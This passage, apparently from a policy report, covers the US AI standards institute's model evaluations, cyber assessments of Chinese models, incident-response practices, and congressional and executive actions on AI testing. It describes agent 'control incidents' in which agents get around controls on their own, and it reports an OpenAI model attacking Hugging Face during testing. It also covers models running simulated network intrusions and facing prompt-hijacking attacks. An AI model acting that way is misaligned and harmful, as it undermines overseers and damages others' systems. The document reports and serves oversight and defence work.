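| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
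| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

The institute combined such scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. It treated models as students and tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The institute then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

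The institute then put the models' abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. By this formula, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

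To convert differences in score into months, the institute used 16 benchmarks to plot the ability of 35 models against their release dates. It then fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

The institute gave a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points for V4 Pro's ability, but none for the eight-month gap. If the American frontier rose from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's in those eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month, so an error of 28 points would change the gap by about two weeks. This sampling error is therefore a minor problem, and the choice of tasks matters far more.

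On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The institute's table partly supports this. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, but it fell far behind on the cyber challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The institute used a single ability score because the method was simple and predicted results well. That method assumes that models differ only in their level of one general ability, which fits V4 Pro poorly. In olympiad mathematics, V4 Pro was much less than eight months behind.

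The institute had two good reasons to reject the suspicion that it had picked tests on which the Chinese model would do badly. It said it had committed to the benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on the questions. One was PortBench, which the institute built itself and which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, whose abstract puzzles came from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen.

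The same secrecy makes the result hard to reproduce. Nobody outside the institute can rerun PortBench, and the institute did not point to a dated list that would confirm its advance commitment. It also ran V4 Pro on only part of the cyber benchmark and estimated the full score statistically, although cyber counted for a fifth of the total. When it published the evaluation in May 2026, it promised fuller accounts of PortBench and its statistical method. It did publish the formula, the weights and the computing budgets, so another laboratory could repeat much of the work on the public benchmarks. It also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

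The cost comparison rests on one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because the institute found no other with similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model had been 35 percent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. The newer result was less welcome for Washington, but the institute published it.

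The figures count only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out customers' spending on failed attempts. The institute also excluded PortBench, because the cost method could not handle its graded scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical faults. In the ability tests, it gave the models the same budgets in tokens (short pieces of words) rather than in money. The tests therefore don't reflect that a user with a fixed sum could buy more attempts from a cheaper model, a limitation the institutes had acknowledged in 2024.

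### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the cyber gap

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, summarized the V4 Pro result as a widening gap. The institute's next assessment suggested a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this Chinese model, released on 16 June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

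Part of the change may come from the choice of tests, since V4 Pro did poorly on an abstract reasoning benchmark in April and the July results include no benchmark of that kind. This makes it risky to treat the two reports as showing a single trend. The July report does improve on the earlier one by showing a 95 percent confidence band around each trend line.

UK AISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's cyber abilities with its own tests. It found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. Because the two teams used partly different tasks, their agreement is better evidence than a narrow error bar from one of them.

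The institute measured the American models' ability with their outer safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests, turned off. It measured their safety with those safeguards on, as the public would find them. It tested the Chinese models without extra filters in both cases, because anyone who downloads them can run them that way. Each choice is defensible, but the measured gap in ability between the American and Chinese models is wider than the gap in the help an ordinary user could get from the released products.

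GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, whereas DeepSeek's models did much worse in 2025. The institute added that users can remove the refusal training from any open-weight model, so these tests show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts.

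In July 2026 the two institutes also tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot's latest model. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

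The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own under such conditions. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

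The institutes had good reason to call the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from that one set of 41 browser flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on the same set in this assessment but 21.4 percent in the institute's own report earlier in the month. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is too small to change the ranking but larger than the 0.9-point margin given in the earlier report.

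### Procurement and incident response

Some of the institute's work makes its testing methods available to others. By May 2026, according to NIST's list, its publications included guidance on the statistics of model evaluations and on the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. On 18 March 2026 it announced a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing.

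That agreement concerns USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and obtain AI systems. According to CAISI (2026), the institute will help develop ways to test performance and security on the tasks officials do. The two agencies plan guidelines for assessing a system before an agency adopts it and tools for measuring how well it works afterward. The agreement does not give the institute a veto over purchases, but if agencies come to rely on its methods, a vendor could lose federal business over a poor result. Most of the institute's findings have less tangible consequences.

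The institute issued the ten incident practices with the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, the practices define a control incident, their central concept, as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

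"Uninstructed," the key term, means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If an agent steals a password because it followed an order that a criminal had hidden in an email, the agencies would treat the theft as instructed, and the case belongs to ordinary cybersecurity. If the agent steals the password on its own initiative to get around a restriction, the theft is a control incident. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if someone has kept the evidence, so the practices call for tamper-resistant logs and for preserving the agent's reasoning and rejected actions.

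The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls on them. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, keeping it away from the systems that monitor it, and attacking those systems to test them. After an incident, developers should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Before restarting, developers can replay the agent's actions to confirm that the new controls would have stopped it.

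One recommendation applies only to incidents during training. The agencies ask developers to design the recovery so that it doesn't reinforce the bad behavior or teach the model to hide it, since carelessly training a model on what happened might do either.

Developers should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and meet their existing legal duties to report. The agencies also invite them to send details of control incidents and near-misses to the institute and the NSA. All ten practices are voluntary, but the lawyers expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

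## The case for a voluntary science and standards center

The proposal with the widest support would have Congress make the institute a permanent part of NIST by statute, without giving it power over companies. It would test models with their developers' consent, help write voluntary standards and advise the agencies that make rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, leads the effort in the House. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, lead it in the Senate. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, have backed the proposal.

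### Why they want a permanent body

Obernolte's main argument is continuity. At a House hearing in early 2026, he said the institute had kept many of the same functions under both presidents. He added that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk. His plan built on recommendations from a bipartisan House task force on AI that he co-led in the previous Congress.

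The institute's short history supports him. Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick later rewrote the institute's tasks in a press statement. Neither man could have dropped a duty that Congress had imposed. A name set by statute would also have survived the "super intelligence" order of September 2026, which did not change statutes. But a statute offers limited protection, because Congress has to provide money every year and a commerce secretary who dislikes the work can appoint a director who does little of it.

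The second reason is trust. A developer that hands over an unreleased model exposes a valuable secret and may also be giving evidence to a future regulator. Supporters of a voluntary center would reduce both risks by keeping it in an agency without enforcement powers and restricting how officials can use the information they receive. In 2023, Anthropic made a related case for funding NIST, and five large developers already have voluntary testing agreements.

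Companies may also cooperate because they fear stricter regulation, as Araujo and colleagues suggested. The bills leave that pressure in place because they do not rule out later regulation by Congress, but they do limit how governments can use what the center learns.

Obernolte also wants the center to provide a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine, banking and aviation. Without a shared center, each agency would need its own AI testers, and few such people are willing to work for government pay. A single team at the center could work out how to test a model for a certain fault, and each agency could then apply the method to the products it oversees.

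This division of labor works better for AI in products that an agency already regulates, such as diagnostic software, than for the weapons and cyber risks that take up much of the institute's time. No sectoral regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid, and MeriTalk noted in 2026 that the country had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Supporters who would leave the rules to others need to explain who would write them for these risks.

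Kratsios and Obernolte also differ on the center's main work. At the early 2026 hearing, Kratsios called codification an "important part of the larger AI agenda" but wanted the center to focus on standards, which he thought would help many industries adopt AI. Obernolte put more weight on testing models.

By July, Kratsios was also describing testing as important. He told Obernolte that the institute could use more resources, partly to recruit experts for "tours of duty" in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools. Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent the institute's mission was. But it happened during OpenAI's own testing, so an outside evaluation shortly before release might have come too late to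 prevent it.

### What H.R. 9363 would set up

By September 2026, Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, had advanced further than the other proposals for the institute. The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a complete replacement text dated 22 June, three days before the House Science Committee approved the bill.

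The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST and three months to appoint a qualified director. This would be the institute's fourth name. (A stray line at the end of the text still calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The director would have to:

- evaluate and improve protections against seven kinds of threat, including tampering with a model, planting instructions in its data, extracting a copy of it, and jailbreaking it
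- set up a process for voluntary testing agreements
- evaluate American systems and those of foreign adversaries, along with security flaws and malign foreign activity
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, then find out whether companies adopt them and what stops those that don't
- compare the progress of American and adversary systems toward important capabilities

The voluntary tests could be classified or unclassified, and would look for risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Agreements would be open to any organization that has shown it can develop or evaluate the systems in question, including private testing firms. A company located in a foreign adversary country could not sign one, though the center could still test its models by other means. The bill uses the definition of "foreign adversary"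 from a defense procurement law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The bill does not name loss of human control among the risks to test for, but the director could still study it, because the list only gives examples and the center may evaluate any AI system the director considers relevant. The center's annual report to Congress would have to cover security-related capabilities that AI could plausibly gain in the coming years. That gives the center more room to consider future risks than Lutnick's 2025 instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks".

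Much of the center's work would concern "covered artificial intelligence systems", a term the bill leaves the center to define. Within 180 days of enactment, the center would have to publish a definition based on characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. It would coordinate on this with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. The center's director could update the definition later.

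Biden's order had relied on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of what a model can do. A definition based on capabilities is closer to the actual concern and can change without a new law. It also gives the executive branch much of the control over the center's scope, since a narrow definition would leave many models outside the duties that refer to covered systems.

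The committee's staff had changed this part within a week. The 16 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) used the term "covered frontier system" and would have had NIST write the definition without those three agencies. The new term could include a small, specialized model, such as one for designing proteins, even if its general abilities were far from the frontier. The change also gives security officials a say in what the center tests.

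The earlier version required the center to publish standards itself, after consulting AI developers. The substitute has the center support the NIST laboratories that work on standards, and requires the director to seek out small businesses, academics and nonprofit organizations when carrying out the center's duties. This shifts the center's role slightly from standards toward testing, which is closer to Obernolte's emphasis than to Kratsios's.

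The director could publish any evaluation but would never have to. Information from a participating company would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could release it only with the company's consent.

The bill does not make clear how far the need for consent would reach. A company's training records are plainly information that it has shared. But when the center's staff run their own test on a model the company supplied, the company could argue that the score also reveals something it provided in confidence. A director who wanted to keep companies cooperating might ask for consent anyway.

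No federal, state, local or tribal government could use information a company shared with the center to regulate that company's related activities. If a developer gave the center records showing that its model recommends dangerous doses of a drug, the Food and Drug Administration could not base a ruling against the developer on those records. The agency could still test the product itself, perhaps with a method the center had published, and act on the results.

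The toolbox that Obernolte promises regulators would contain methods and general findings but not the evidence that companies hand over. This is a reasonable trade if regulators can obtain the product and repeat the test, but a poor one for unreleased models, which only the developer and the center might have seen. Supporters can reply that without protection from disclosure to regulators, the developer might never have shared the evidence at all.

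**Powers.** The center would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Instead, the bill gives the director more access to decision-makers than the head of a small office inside a measurement agency would usually have. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

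The commerce secretary could study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency. The secretary could also recommend more money or different powers, and would have to send the study to Congress within 30 days of finishing it. Members who suspect that a voluntary center will be too weak can point to this clause as a way to revisit the question, although the secretary does not have to do the study.

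The law creating the center would expire after five years. A center established in early 2027 would last through the start of a new presidential term in January 2029 but lapse in early 2032, a year before the next term begins. The bill's main purpose is continuity, and five years provides only a modest amount. The deadline does force Congress to revisit a field that changes quickly. The bill also authorizes funds through fiscal year 2032, most of which would fall after such a center had expired.

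### Three other versions of the idea

Cantwell and Young introduced S. 3952, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026 with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version had passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024. Neither that version nor a House counterpart from the same year became law.

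The center in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is closer to a traditional standards office. Its mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The bill gives it 17 functions, including some far from frontier testing, such as methods for labeling AI-generated images, quality standards for scientific training data, and a list of occupations that deserve priority in AI training. A consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups would advise the center at least quarterly.

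The Senate bill protects companies' secrets differently, by letting only the center and the company see material the company marked confidential, although the center could share combined data with identifying details removed. Read literally, this rule would exclude evaluators from the National Security Agency or the Energy Department, who can take part in the institute's tests under its 2026 agreements. The House bill has no such limit. The Senate bill does provide for classified security testing, but mainly through a separate program that NIST would run with the Energy Department.

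Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a broader bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also covers deepfakes, whistleblowers and AI education. The opening section of the 21 April text would establish a center to study the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI, keeping the word "safety" that the administration removed from the institute's name. The center would support research on risks over several timescales, and anyone could report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously. However, its main activities are all optional, and it depends on Congress for money. The bill has the same ban on regulatory use of shared information as Obernolte's.

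The fourth version is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the center would develop voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, evaluate systems and monitor progress in the field. The draft would authorize $100 million a year, five times the sum in H.R. 9363.

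| Proposal | Stage | Center's main work | Duration | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 | Security tests, comparison with adversaries' systems, support for standards | Five years | No preemption, but states may not regulate a company with information it gave the center |
| S. 3952 (Young and Cantwell) | Introduced on 26 February 2026 | Voluntary best practices, testing methods, content labeling | No end date in the section on the center | No preemption |
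| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Draft published on 4 June 2026, then split into separate bills | Security guidelines, evaluations, monitoring of AI progress | Money authorized for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 | Three-year preemption of state laws on how developers build models |
| American Leadership in AI Act (Lieu) | Text dated 21 April 2026 | Optional evaluations, measurement research, support for standards | Six years | No preemption, but the same limit on shared information as in H.R. 9363 |

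### How codification became tied to preemption

Only one of the four proposals would preempt, or displace, state AI laws, but the dispute over state laws has affected the prospects of all four. Technology companies and many Republicans want Congress to preempt state AI laws because the states have been so active. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

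An earlier attempt at preemption failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans in Congress were promoting similar language again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

Trump then tried to act without Congress, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether or not the courts agree with him, a statute would be a much firmer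 basis for preempting them. After a 99 to 1 defeat, supporters of such a statute had to offer their opponents something in return.

The Great American AI Act offered a permanent center and new federal duties for the largest developers in exchange for a three-year limit on state law. It is easier to ask the states to accept such a limit if a federal body is already studying the same risks. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, said the alternative was a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would hold American companies back in competition with China.

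The limit applied to state rules on how developers build AI models and left states free to regulate how people use them. Laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would also have stayed in force. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the limit would cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Federal law would have taken over frontier safety, the subject of laws in California, New York and Illinois.

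The center does little to justify displacing those laws, because it cannot require anything. Illinois's new law requires annual independent audits of frontier models, the first state law to do so according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). A voluntary federal test is no substitute for a mandatory audit. The draft needed binding duties to fill that gap, and Obernolte and Trahan later put them in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

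State lawmakers quickly objected to the three-year limit. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use the limit in court to get other state measures struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of the signers, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia spoke on a panel with Butler and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, on 1 December. Schruers replied that companies need consistent rules in all 50 states and that inconsistent ones hurt small firms most, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Inconsistent rules do burden companies, but his example was laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Such laws regulate how companies offer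 their services, so the draft's limit on rules for building models would probably have left that conflict in place.

Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft by subject because, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The center went to the Science Committee in H.R. 9363, which has no preemption clause. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Members put off resolving disputes over funding and the number of experts the center could hire.

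Obernolte said in September that the separate pieces could be recombined into one bill for a vote in December. That may be the only way to get the center time on the House floor, but it would again make the center's approval depend on the dispute over state laws.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the AI bills that the House Science Committee approved had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a combined vote in December. But by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, and she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

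The annual defense bill offered another route, since Congress often uses it to pass measures that would struggle to get a vote of their own. The 2020 law that H.R. 9363 amends was part of a defense bill. The House passed its version of this year's bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the bill's technology provisions, which include a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, but mentions nothing on the institute. The Senate had failed to open debate a week earlier, and in mid-October it still had only a committee version, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

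Negotiators could still add the institute to the final text. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers pressing for AI measures in November, but those measures all concerned exports of advanced chips to China. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions. There was no comparable public push for the institute, so at the start of December it looked unlikely to be included.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Every bill it has not passed will lapse, and the Science Committee's unanimous vote will no longer count. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and take them through committee again. The institute will not lapse with the bills because it has never depended on a statute, and its agreements with developers do not need one.

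Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will decide which bills come up first. A new version of H.R. 9363 should find support among them, since every Democrat who voted on the original in committee was in favor. Some may now see less reason to settle for a center without powers, but any bill they passed would still need Trump's signature or a veto override.

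## The case for putting national security first

H.R. 9363 would leave AI testing in a measurement agency and have security officials contribute to it. Other officials would reverse that arrangement. They think the government should focus on a few severe risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the AI systems of rival states. In their view, the agencies that already hold secrets about these threats and work to counter them should lead, and the institute should support them with its technical skills.

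This view gained ground in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected organizations access so they could repair their software first. By May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate such models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access, but he also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

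### Secrets, scope and support in both parties

The most practical argument is that some tests require classified knowledge. Testers need to know the right answer to grade a model's answer, and the right answers to some questions about weapons are classified. Knowing what foreign hackers can already do and which weaknesses in government networks are still open also helps testers judge how much a hacking model adds to the threat. This is a strong reason for the security agencies to take part but a weaker reason to put them in charge, because civilian staff can get security clearances and the institute's 2026 agreements already allow classified tests.

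Security agencies can also act on what they find. If testers find that models can exploit a common piece of software, for example, CISA can issue a directive requiring civilian federal agencies to fix it, while NIST can only publish advice.

Supporters of a short list also expect it to prevent mission creep, the gradual addition of tasks that an office was not set up to do. The institute's history is mixed evidence for this. Since June 2025 its leaders have described its work in terms of security and competition, yet its tasks have grown to include Chinese censorship, foreign regulation and the obstacles that keep hospitals from using AI. Describing the work as security has evidently done little to limit it, but a written list of risks might do more, provided officials treat it as complete.

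The political argument is easier to support. Biden, in a memorandum of October 2024, and Lutnick, in a statement of June 2025, both told the institute to test for cyber and weapons risks. Every member of the House Science Committee who voted on H.R. 9363, a bill built around security testing, supported it. Tests for bias have no comparable support among Republicans. But agreement that a risk is serious does not settle which agency should look for it, as Himes's wish to include Commerce shows.

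### The 2024 taskforce and the British institute

In two earlier models for a security-centered approach, a civilian body led the testing. The US institute chaired TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), the taskforce it had set up in November 2024, and the other agencies contributed expertise that a small office could not have hired. A nuclear weapons specialist could help design or judge a test without the Energy Department taking over the program.

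The British government narrowed its institute's purpose more openly. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. This list of security risks was longer than the one American supporters usually give, because it included fraud and child sexual abuse, which the police deal with daily.

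Kyle kept the institute in the science department, but it has close ties to the intelligence services. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

The NCSC also advised the institute on a series of simulated networks harder to attack than its earlier ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no planted way in. In December 2026 the institute published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched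 off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

The British case supports the narrow scope but counts against the claim that intelligence agencies need to lead. A civilian institute used the agencies' knowledge to build a demanding test of the models and then made the results public.

### What Trump ordered on 2 June 2026

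The Trump administration chose to put the security agencies in charge. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in early May the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. The administration then drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to the most capable models. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony because he feared parts of the draft would slow American companies down.

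The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier draft, called the cut a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

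The main provisions are in section 3. Three agencies, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, had 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of secret tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. According to the text in the Federal Register, the framework should let a developer do the following:

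1. Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will also get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. The government would therefore see the model before the banks or software companies chosen to defend themselves with it, and the public might have to wait much longer. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out.

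The NSA director's role is less clear than most summaries suggest. After describing the tests and the threshold, the order gives "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defense officials. The most natural reading is that the NSA director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes the phrase to mean that the director decides which models meet it. A letter published by the Office of Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, says that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides on sharing the results. The first two readings give the head of an intelligence agency the final decision on the program's scope.

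Section 3 ends by specifying that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This limits only what officials may do under that section, so it is narrower than a ban on such requirements. Later in June the administration used export controls, a separate legal power, to restrict two Anthropic models.

### NIST's part in the order

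The order does not mention the institute. It mentions NIST only once, as the office through which the commerce secretary is to advise the three lead agencies on the tests and the framework.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who must be consulted | NIST's part | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber tests and threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), science adviser, commerce secretary (through NIST) | Consulted | 60 days |
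| The final determination | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA director, other defense officials | None | None given |
| Voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | As for the tests | Consulted | 60 days |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | None | 30 days |

NIST ended up as an adviser, but accounts disagree about whether the abandoned May draft gave it a more direct role. According to BGR Group, the draft had the agencies consult NIST's director, and the signed version added the commerce secretary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) instead reports that the draft named the secretary and the final text added NIST.

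The lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they could ask the institute to build or run some of the tests, and they may well have done so. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, he spoke of the importance of "closely engaging with the safety institutes" in the United States and Britain. But the order gives the institute no right to take part, whereas Biden's memorandum had made it the developers' main point of contact.

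### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not plan to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what it contained.

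One important limit did become public. In August the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models. On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models. A company can withdraw or restrict a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

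It is hard to tell how much developers have used the program. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models", but he did not name a company that had supplied an unreleased one. Altman made his remarks about Astra the following week. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

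Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to obtain it. The government handed over 132 pages in September. The AI critic Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed in the subtitle of a post, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

### Gold Eagle

The order's clearinghouse is meant to coordinate work on software flaws. AI can now find these flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organizations may duplicate work on one flaw and miss others. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026 and said it was already operating.

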